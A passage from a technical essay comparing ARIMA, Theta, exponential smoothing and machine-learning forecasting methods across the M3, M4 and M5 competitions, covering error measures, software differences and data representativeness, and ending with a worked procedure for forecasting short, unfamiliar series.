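Theta's lead over B-J automatic in M3 was larger, at 6% of Naïve 2's error. The M4 sample of 1,000 monthly series suggests that chance would shift a score over 3,003 series by at most a little under 2% of that error, so Theta's lead is unlikely to be luck. Damped-trend smoothing led B-J automatic by less than 3% of Naïve 2's error, and that lead is much less certain.

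Rank tests and average errors can also disagree. On the simulated demand series in *Foundation or Formula?*, TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate than the seasonal no-change forecast on 65% to 72% of the series, but the no-change forecast failed badly on a minority. TimesFM-3 was clearly ahead at every series length on a t-test, which compares average errors, but a rank-based test detected no difference. In M4, the MCB test did not find a significant difference between Smyl's winning hybrid and at least the next four entries: FFORMA, Pawlikowski and Chorowska's, Jaganathan and Prakash's, and Fiorucci and Louzada's.

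Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler introduced MCB to forecasting in *The M3 Competition*, their 2005 follow-up to M3, which Hibon had co-organised. They confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others and that complexity had no relationship with accuracy. Contrary to M3's published conclusions, they found that the error measures agreed with one another to a significant degree, and their tests did not prove that an average of methods is more accurate than the individual methods in it.

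Armstrong (2007) objected in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* that Koning and colleagues had tested averaging with the wrong comparison. They asked whether the average beat the best of its three component methods, while M3's organisers had asked whether it beat a typical one. Forecasters rarely know in advance which component will be best, so the organisers' question is usually the practical one. In M3, the average's error was 4.7% smaller than its typical component's, and in Armstrong's review of 30 earlier studies the mean reduction was 12.5%.

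With M4's 100,000 series, a difference in accuracy can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. This supports part of Armstrong's case for replacing significance tests with effect sizes, confidence intervals and replications. But abolishing the tests goes too far for someone who has to judge whether a gap of 0.006 in OWA could be due to chance.

### The error measure

The sMAPE is symmetric only in the sense that swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves it unchanged. It does not treat forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount equally. If the actual value is 100, the errors are:

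| Forecast | Ordinary percentage error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 120 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 50% | 40.0% |

A low forecast makes the sMAPE's denominator smaller, which raises the error score, so the measure favours methods that tend to forecast too high. This bias probably does not explain Theta's lead over ARIMA. Most business and economic series grow, and Theta projects only half of the fitted trend, so if anything it should forecast too low more often than an ARIMA model with a full trend.

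M3's other measures have problems too. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that ranks depend on which other methods took part and don't show how large the errors are. A relative error is infinite or undefined when the no-change forecast is exactly right. This can easily happen in real data, as it does in M3 series N0472, which has consecutive equal values. The M4 organisers responded to such criticism by including the MASE in the official score.

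The choice between sMAPE and MASE changes ARIMA's position most when the methods are close together. Among the seven standard methods in M4, ARIMA was fourth by sMAPE and second by MASE. On the 1,045 monthly M3 series of the 2018 study, it was sixth by sMAPE and first by MASE. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, reran the main methods on all of M3 with recent software. Their figures give these differences between auto.arima's average error and Theta's:

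| M3 data | By sMAPE | By MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2% larger | 7% larger |
| Quarterly | 9% larger | 7% larger |
| Monthly | 8% larger | 2% larger |
| Other | 9% smaller | 19% smaller |
| All series | 6% larger | 3% larger |

Theta remains ahead of ARIMA overall under both sMAPE and MASE, but its lead is half as large under MASE. Most of that difference comes from the monthly data, probably because sMAPE gives more weight to volatile series. Percentage errors on monthly micro series are often several times those on macroeconomic series, so micro series dominate an average sMAPE but have less influence on the average MASE. If so, ARIMA loses to Theta mainly on the more volatile monthly series.

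ARIMA does worse when the score covers prediction intervals. In the same rerun, Smyl and colleagues calculated intervals that should contain 90% of outcomes. For yearly series, ARIMA's intervals contained only 73%, compared with 78% for Theta and 79% for ETS. For monthly series, ARIMA's intervals contained 86%. Over all the series, ARIMA's interval score was 12% worse than Theta's and 16% worse than that of ETS. A forecaster who needs to know how wrong a yearly forecast might be therefore has more reason to avoid ARIMA than the accuracy of its point forecasts suggests.

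### The software

An ARIMA entry in a competition is the output of one version of one program. On M3, updates to the R package lowered auto.arima's sMAPE from 13.85% to 13.57%. The change is about a third of the remaining gap to Theta, so Theta is more accurate than either version.

The software version has mattered more for ETS. Its older sMAPE of 18.7% on M3's yearly series put it behind B-J automatic and Naïve 2. Smyl and colleagues calculated 17.0%, which puts it ahead of both. They suggested that the program's default settings had changed. Anyone who cites the older result as evidence that ARIMA suits yearly data better than exponential smoothing is relying on out-of-date software.

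Programs by different developers vary as well. Nixtla compared three automatic ARIMA programs on M4 data:

| M4 data | Nixtla's program (MASE) | pmdarima for Python (MASE) | auto.arima in R (MASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3.26 | 3.35 | 4.46 |
| Weekly | 2.34 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Hourly | 0.92 | failed | 1.02 |

Nixtla was testing its own product, and the R program did better on daily and hourly data in the competition than in Nixtla's test, so part of the difference may come from the settings.

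Such differences can arise even when programs follow nearly the same steps. The EViews developers attributed its small advantage over the R package on M3 to a different routine for finding the best coefficients and a check of whether to take logarithms. EViews also had to limit its search to one past value and one past error for very short series, so a program that searches more widely may choose a different model for the same series.

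The M4 organisers dealt with this problem by publishing code. Makridakis and colleagues report that they fully replicated almost half of the submissions, including the top nine. Most of M3's best-known ARIMA entries came from commercial packages whose code outsiders could not inspect. Replication shows that a program produced the forecasts credited to it, but not that another ARIMA program would have produced similar ones. In M4, changing the program changed ARIMA's OWA by about twice the gap between ARIMA and Theta, so the order of those two methods is weak evidence about the models themselves.

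Some rankings also reflect human judgment. The makers of Forecast Pro came first on M4's weekly data by reviewing their software's initial forecasts and revising the doubtful ones. ARIMA's forecasts in M4 had no such review.

### The choice of series

M4's series are a random sample of the organisers' database, so they should represent it well. It is harder to establish whether the database represents what people need to forecast. Nearly all the series are yearly, quarterly or monthly, and most come from business and economics, while many companies now forecast daily or hourly.

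Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) compared the characteristics of older collections with those of M4 in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* and concluded that many popular benchmarks may deviate from reality. But they assumed that M4 reflects the real world, so their comparison cannot test that assumption and can only show that conclusions from an older collection might not carry over to series like M4's. The conclusions about standard methods mostly did carry over, since the M3 ranking reappeared in M4 with few changes.

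Practitioners complained about what M4 left out. In their commentary *The M4 Forecasting Competition* (2019), Brundage and Fry, both forecasters at Google, welcomed the competition but saw differences between M4 and the problems they work on. They proposed five themes for future competitions and compared M4's data with those of a web traffic competition that ran at about the same time.

In *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) called the M competitions' 40-year exclusion of series with intermittent demand a sin of commission. They estimated that 60% of the items in a typical warehouse have such demand, meaning that many periods have no sales. They also objected to anonymous series, because real forecasters know what they are forecasting and often override the software. They wanted participants to forecast known products every two or three months,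 and for finance they preferred a few named series to thousands of anonymous ones that move together.

An ordinary ARIMA model treats sales as a quantity that moves continuously up and down, which fits poorly when most values are zero. Because M3 and M4 lack such intermittent data, they offer almost no evidence about ARIMA for spare parts. The missing product names matter less for comparing automatic methods, since ARIMA, Theta and exponential smoothing could not have used them.

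Makridakis and colleagues replied that no competition can be fully representative. A perfect one would include all the real data that anyone needs to forecast and any useful background information, and entrants would have to forecast in real time. They compared competitions to laboratory experiments, from which researchers can learn something about causes without reproducing everyday conditions. This is a fair defence of running competitions, but it doesn't show that the M4 ranking applies to a particular company's data.

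Averaging over a mixed collection can also hide which series a method forecasts well. When Mallona left the hourly series out of the equally weighted M4 ranking, one entry moved 13 places.

Riba, Malan and Mudimu, in *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, ran ten methods on 300 M4 series, 100 each from the yearly, quarterly and monthly data. ARIMA had the third-lowest average sMAPE, 9.8%, behind two machine-learning methods with 9.0% and 9.1%. No method was the most accurate on more than 16% of the series. Every method was the most accurate on some series, including a random walk with drift, which had by far the worst average sMAPE.

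Coming first on some series is weaker evidence than it seems that a method suits those series. Ten equally accurate methods would each come first on about 10% of the series by luck. Riba and colleagues also compared the five machine-learning methods with the five statistical ones as groups, and the machine-learning group won by 6.9% to 8.2%. But for each series, they counted only the lowest error in each group. A forecaster could achieve these scores only by knowing the outcomes before choosing the method. The sample was also unusual, with a median of 365 known values in its monthly series, compared with 202 in M4's.

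The general argument still holds. FFORMA and MetaARIMA both gained accuracy by matching models to the features of a series, so some of the variation between series is predictable, though probably much less than a count of winners suggests.

### Repeated use of the same data

Researchers still use M3's outcomes to show that new methods work. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that methods now tend to overfit the M3 data, and that researchers sometimes choose settings ad hoc to reach the desired accuracy on outcomes they already know.

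This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and chance makes their M3 scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will look 0.19 points better than it really is. If many teams do this and only the successful ones publish, the apparent progress grows. Developers have an incentive to keep trying, since Hyndsight urged makers of good forecasting software to aim for at least Theta's accuracy on M3.

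M3 is still in use. Smyl and colleagues focused their 2023 experiments on it, describing it as the standard benchmark for decades and still highly representative. Their method had an sMAPE of 12.3%, against 12.8% for Theta, and they believe this is the best M3 result for a method that uses one series at a time. They chose limits on its coefficients partly because those limits gave good forecasts in practice. It is unclear how much of the half-point advantage would hold on new series.

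Testing on several collections helps, because a setting that fits M3 by luck is unlikely to fit the others equally well. *Extending the Theta forecasting method to GLMs, GAMs, GLMBOOST and attention* (Moudiki, 2025) uses about 28,000 series from the first M competition, M3, a tourism competition and the yearly part of M4. But all of those outcomes were public too, and pretrained models may have been trained on them.

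Reuse of the M3 data casts doubt on the later M3 results of auto.arima and ETS, but not on the original ranking of Theta and B-J automatic. M4 tested the newer programs on new data. ARIMA was much closer to Theta there than in M3, so any tuning to M3 evidently did not prevent auto.arima from producing reasonable forecasts for other series.

### Tourism and retail sales

Two other competitions produced different rankings, plausibly because of the data they used. Athanasopoulos and colleagues organised the 2011 tourism competition, which used 1,311 tourism-related series. They found that automatic ARIMA and ETS forecast the monthly and quarterly series well, while a no-change forecast was hard to beat on yearly data.

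In the MetaARIMA tests, automatic ARIMA's error was 15% smaller than Theta's on the monthly tourism series but 2% larger on M3's monthly series. Tourism has strong seasonal peaks, which can change as destinations become more popular or holidays move. A seasonal ARIMA model can follow such changes, while Theta's seasonal indices stay fixed. On the yearly tourism series, which have no seasonal pattern to follow, ARIMA's error was 5% larger than Theta's.

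Machine-learning methods took the leading places in M5, held in 2020, after doing badly on their own in M4. Most of the leading methods built large numbers of decision trees. The competition used about 42,000 series of daily sales at Walmart, from single products in single stores up to totals for whole states.

Several features of the retail data help explain the reversal. The series are closely related because the same product sells in several stores and all the stores share a calendar. A model trained on all of them can learn from similar products how a holiday affects a product's sales. M5 also supplied data on prices and special events. Makridakis and colleagues had planned to add such information to test whether it improved on forecasts from past values alone. Many products sell nothing on most days, so M5 included the intermittent series whose absence Nikolopoulos and colleagues had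 criticised. An ARIMA model fitted to one product's sales cannot use the prices or the other series, and it handles the zeros badly.

Bojer and Meldgaard, in *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six contests held before M5 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. These contests used daily and weekly business data, with extra variables or information about how the series were related. As in M5, methods that learned across many series tended to beat those fitted to one series at a time.

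## Choosing a method when little is known about the series

For someone forecasting from a dozen yearly figures, with no description of what they measure, the M3 and M4 results are the main evidence about which method to use, because they show how the methods did on thousands of other unfamiliar series. The methods that won M5 and the Kaggle contests used prices, calendars and thousands of related series, none of which this forecaster has.

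### What the forecaster lacks

A forecaster has little prior information when they lack a long history, explanatory variables, a known generating process, related series and expert knowledge. Any one of these would change the choice of method.

Flexible methods that learn from the series itself do better when the series has a long history. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) argues that machine learning lost to simpler methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series because the series were too short, with an average of 118 values. According to *Forecasting very long time series*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, standard models often work well up to about 200 values. Beyond that, there is enough data to show how the model differs from the real process.

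A longer history helps only if the series has kept behaving in the same way. *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity* (Makridakis, 1995) plots inflation-adjusted copper prices over four periods. The price falls over about two years, holds steady over 14, rises over about 45 and falls over the whole period since 1800. A trend method would give a different forecast depending on which period it was fitted to.

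When explanatory variables are available, regression tends to be the better choice, or decision trees if there are many series, as in M5. The forecaster needs to know or predict the variables' future values, and a short history supports very few variables. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a study of television audiences for sporting events that had 34 past observations. A regression on one variable had errors 37% smaller than two more complex regressions on the same data.

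A forecaster who knows the generating process only has to estimate the coefficients, and ARIMA with the true orders did very well in the simulations described earlier. But forecasters can rarely identify the process from the data alone. Free Range Statistics' *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015) simulated series from a model that uses one past value and ran auto.arima on them. The program picked exactly that model for 29% of the series with 20 values, and for only 41% of those with 10,240. These figures overstate the harm to forecasts, because some of the wrong models would have forecast almost as well as the right one.

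Having related series is a reason to choose a method trained on all of them together, and even a few can help. In a test on very different new products that Green and Armstrong report, forecasts based on the sales of similar products had errors 43% smaller than those of three established complex models. In the International Institute of Forecasters' *FORESIGHT, Issue 6* (2007), Michael Leonard recommends borrowing information from totals and similar series when a seasonal series is short. A forecaster who has no related series can use a pretrained model as a partial substitute for them.

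Expert knowledge can justify overriding a trend. A shopkeeper who knows that a rival will soon open next door should forecast lower sales than the history suggests. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) advise forecasters to be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the situation. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in a commentary on that rule, give two counterexamples and argue that no extrapolation method suits every problem. A forecaster given an unlabelled series has no knowledge of the situation to draw on and has to rely on what usually works.

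### How many values a model needs

*Forecasting very short time series*, from the same textbook, explains that the only firm requirement is to have more observations than parameters. A regression with a straight-line trend and a separate level for each month has 13 coefficients, so it needs at least 14 months of data. An ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ model has only two coefficients, but differencing uses up 13 observations, so it needs at least 16.

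In *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) discuss the minimum number of observations needed for regression, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. They warn that reaching the minimum does not guarantee a good estimate of the seasonal pattern. How much more data is needed depends on how noisy the series is, so they consider published tables of sample sizes too simple.

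Software manuals still give minimum series lengths. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure* gives a minimum of 30 observations, and Minitab's *Enter your data for Winters' Method* recommends four or five full seasonal cycles for a seasonal version of Holt's method. According to the textbook, there is no justification for the figure of 30.

A better guide is how much forecast error each parameter adds. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, cites a result by Ledolter and Abraham that every unnecessary parameter raises the mean squared forecast error by $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of past values. Monthly seasonality takes 11 parameters. If there is no seasonal pattern, estimating one from 24 months of data adds 11/24, or 46%, to the mean squared error, and estimating one from 60 months adds 18%.

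If there is a seasonal pattern, ignoring it adds the average squared seasonal effect to the error. Estimating all 11 parameters is worthwhile when the typical effect is larger than $\sigma\sqrt{11/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This threshold is $0.68\sigma$ with two years of data and $0.43\sigma$ with five. Minitab's recommendation is therefore sensible for moderate seasonal patterns but too strict for strong ones. Green and Armstrong note that seasonal adjustment reduced the average percentage error from 23.0% to 17.7% on 68 monthly economic series from the first M competition.

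Fitting a few sine and cosine waves is a compromise for series with only one or two cycles. R-bloggers' *Seasonal decomposition of short time series* (2018) does this for a monthly series of 20 values. One pair of waves needs two parameters instead of 11, but the method assumes a smooth pattern, so it would miss a sudden jump in December sales.

Non-seasonal ARIMA models can work with less data than the manuals suggest, because the AICc keeps them small. On very short series, automatic ARIMA mostly chooses among simple methods. The textbook applies auto.arima to the 144 series in the first M competition that had fewer than 20 values. The program chose a model with no coefficients for 54 of them, one coefficient for 73, and two or three for the other 17. A model with no coefficients is either pure noise or a random walk, and the random walk gives the no-change forecast. An earlier run in Hyndsight's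 *Fitting models to short time series* produced 32 models with no coefficients and 95 with one, so 127 of the 144 again had at most one.

### Information criterion or hold-out test

A forecaster can choose a model by an information criterion such as the AICc, or hold back the last few values and see which model forecasts them best. The AICc uses every value for fitting and estimates accuracy one step ahead. A hold-out test can measure accuracy at the horizon the forecaster needs, and can compare methods of any kind, including ARIMA models with different amounts of differencing. On a short series, however, a hold-out test leaves less data for fitting and bases the choice on only a few forecast errors.

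Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, tested hold-out selection with twelve candidate methods, including no-change forecasts, exponential smoothing, Theta and auto.arima. They used 998 M3 series with at least 126 monthly values. The first forecasts used 48 values, and the methods then competed on the next 42 before the final test. They repeated the exercise on 251 series from a British maker of household and personal care products, which had only 40 months of data. The median percentage errors were:

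| Data | Best past method used for all series | Plain average of methods | Hold-out choice for each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, long monthly series | 7.4 | 7.6 | **7.2** |
| Company, 40 months | 31.4 | **27.8** | 29.3 |

Choosing a method for each series worked slightly better than averaging when the histories were long, but worse when they were short. The company's data were also far noisier and the final test used only two starting points, so the length of the history may not be the whole explanation.

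Even the successful hold-out selection on the M3 data reduced the error only from 7.4% to 7.2%. Knowing the best method for each series in advance would have reduced it to 5.3%, so selection achieved about a tenth of the possible gain. It worked best on the quarter of series where the methods kept much the same ranking over time, which is hard to check with a short history.

Fildes and Petropoulos also tried choosing the method with the smallest squared error within the known history, but this did worse than the hold-out rules. This result is not evidence against the AICc because their rule, unlike the AICc, did not penalize extra parameters. They cite a 2006 study by Billah and colleagues, which found that on part of the M3 data, information criteria were slightly better than a hold-out test at choosing among smoothing models. Billah and colleagues suspected that their hold-out samples were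 too small.

Neither approach is very reliable at long horizons. Makridakis reports that the correlation between how well a model fits the past and how well it forecasts is about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead and falls to zero by the twelfth. For a short series, it is therefore reasonable to use the AICc to choose the orders of an ARIMA model, then average its forecast with others instead of trying to pick the best one.

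### A procedure for a short, unfamiliar series

1. **Compute the no-change forecast.** It requires no estimation, and a more elaborate method is only worth using if it is likely to do better. That is not guaranteed. Green and Armstrong describe a 1986 test on 15 weekly economic indicators in which the no-change forecast was more accurate on average than six more complex methods.
2. **Look for a seasonal pattern only with at least two full cycles.** With two or three, use a smooth wave or average a seasonal and a non-seasonal forecast. With four or five, estimate a separate index for each season. If there is an obvious reason for a pattern, such as school holidays, keep it even if the software finds none, since automatic ARIMA missed the yearly pattern in every simulated series with two cycles.
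3. **Damp any trend.** Half the average past change is a sensible default, because a short history gives a poor estimate of the trend and real trends tend to fade.
4. **Average three or four different methods with equal weights.** Armstrong gave this advice in 1984, adding that the methods should be cheap and as different as possible. A no-change forecast, Theta or damped-trend smoothing, and an ARIMA model with at most one difference would do. A pretrained model is a useful addition when the history is short. Leave ARIMA out if there are too few values to estimate even one coefficient with any precision, or if its forecast is implausible.
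5. **Widen the prediction intervals.** Makridakis cites a study in which 17% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals one period ahead, and 26% six periods ahead. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals should have been about 1.4 times as wide one period ahead and 1.7 times as wide at six.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster knows only twelve yearly values of a series and needs a forecast for three years ahead. The values are 50, 53, 51, 56, 58, 57, 61, 60, 64, 63, 67 and 66. The series rose by 16 over eleven years, an average of 1.45 a year.

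| Method | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | Growth stops |
| Half drift | 68.2 | Growth continues at half its past average |
| Full drift | 70.4 | Growth continues at its past average |

The half-drift forecast is also the average of the other two, so it suits a forecaster who thinks growth is equally likely to stop or continue.

The AICc hardly separates the two extremes. The yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2.66, so the standard error of their average is $2.66/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.80. A random walk with drift has an AICc only 0.07 lower than one without. Choosing the model with the lower AICc would move the forecast from 66 to 70.4 on the basis of that small difference.

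A hold-out test gives a clearer answer, but a different one depending on the cut-off. These are the mean absolute errors when each method forecasts the next three years:

| Last year used | No change | Half drift | Full drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.00 | **1.28** | 2.33 |
| 8 | 4.67 | 3.24 | **1.81** |
| 9 | 2.00 | **1.25** | 2.17 |

Full drift is the worst method with a cut-off at year 7 or 9 and the best with a cut-off at year 8, because the series has recently alternated between high and low years. Year 8 was low, so any forecast that started there needed a steep trend to catch up with the later values.

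The last known year was also a low one. The correlation between one year's change and the next is −0.77, and an ARIMA model can use this alternation, which a random walk does not model. An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a constant forecasts a rebound to about 72. Its AICc is about 7 lower than that of the random walk with drift, which by that measure is strong support for the ARIMA model. A fitted straight line gives almost the same forecast, 71.8.

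The history therefore contains more evidence for growth than the simple drift calculation suggests. The series rose by between 2 and 7 units over every three-year stretch, so a no-change forecast would have been too low each time. Someone confident that this pattern will continue should forecast more than the 68.2 given by half drift. Half drift is a precaution against a slowdown, which twelve values are too few to rule out. If the series stays at 66, half drift will miss by 2.2 and the ARIMA model by about 6.

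Following the fourth step, the forecaster could average the no-change forecast (66), the Theta forecast with a smoothing weight of 0.5 (68.4) and the ARIMA forecast (72). The result is 68.8, which is close to a forecast that uses half the drift but includes some allowance for the rebound.

The uncertainty is much larger than the differences between these forecasts. The random-walk formula gives a 95% interval of about 10 units either side, or 59 to 79 around the average. The straight line gives a much narrower interval, 68 to 76, which excludes the latest value. The random-walk interval is safer, and it probably doesn't need to be any wider, because the formula doesn't account for the alternation and so overstates how far the series has tended to move in three years.

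### The argument over simplicity

This procedure relies on simple methods, which Green and Armstrong argue forecasters should always use. They reviewed 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

They define a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it. The number of variables does not matter, and an average of several forecasts counts as simple. They searched for cases where complexity helped and asked other researchers for examples, but found no paper in which the balance of evidence favored complex methods.

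The 27% figure is a poor guide to what a forecaster would gain today. Green and Armstrong calculated that the simple methods' errors were 34% smaller than the complex methods' in the first M competition and 27% smaller in the second, a small one published in 1993. In M3 the difference was less than 1%. They suggest that entrants had learned which complex methods fail and stopped submitting them. They also gave small studies as much weight as M3 in their overall average, and judged for themselves how complex each method was. They call these judgments crude and do not present their estimate as definitive.

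In Armstrong's 1984 review of 39 studies, 21 found a negligible difference between sophisticated and simple methods, 11 favoured the sophisticated method and seven the simple one. This supports the view that complexity brought little benefit, but not the view that it usually does harm.

However, the top two methods in M4, Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA, were complex. Few users could explain them, but both beat all the simple benchmarks.

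Much of the disagreement disappears once complexity fitted to one series is separated from complexity learned across many. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, use a standard result from machine learning to explain the difference. Suppose a method picks one forecasting rule from a set of $|\mathcal H|$ rules after seeing $N$ independent observations, and errors lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

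$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the known data and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data. The square root limits how far $E_{\text{out}}$ can exceed $E_{\text{in}}$. With 20 observations, 1,000 rules and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.51, so a good fit guarantees almost nothing about new data. If a method picks a single rule for 10,000 such series together, $N$ is 200,000 and the limit falls to 0.005. Even with $10^{432}$ rules to choose from, the limit would be only 0.05. Observations in real time series are not independent, so these exact figures do not apply to them, but they illustrate why pooled data can support far more complexity.

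Fitting each series separately can also be more complex than fitting one equation to all of them. Ten thousand smoothing models with three coefficients each require 30,000 estimates, while a single equation might need a few dozen. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that pooled linear equations could forecast competitively with far fewer parameters than even the simplest separate methods. Such an equation might well count as simple under Green and Armstrong's definition.

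The series also do not have to be alike. A pooled rule takes a series' history as its input, so it can forecast differently for different histories. In principle, it can reproduce any forecasts that separate models would make, because it has to give two series the same forecast only if their histories are identical, and a method fitted to each series separately would do the same. In practice, the pooled rule may need to use observations from further back in each series to match the separate models.

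This fits the M4 simulation described earlier, in which Smyl's hybrid beat a no-change forecast only when it learned from all the series together. Green and Armstrong's advice is therefore sound for anything a forecaster estimates from one short series, including the orders of an ARIMA model, but it is a much weaker argument against methods that learn from thousands of series.

A pretrained model is complex, but its developer estimated its parameters from other data, so a short history cannot make it overfit in the usual way. Green and Armstrong also object that a user who cannot explain a forecast will find it harder to notice when it is wrong, and that objection still applies to pretrained models. This is a good reason to average a pretrained model's forecast with those of simpler methods, and to compare it with them.
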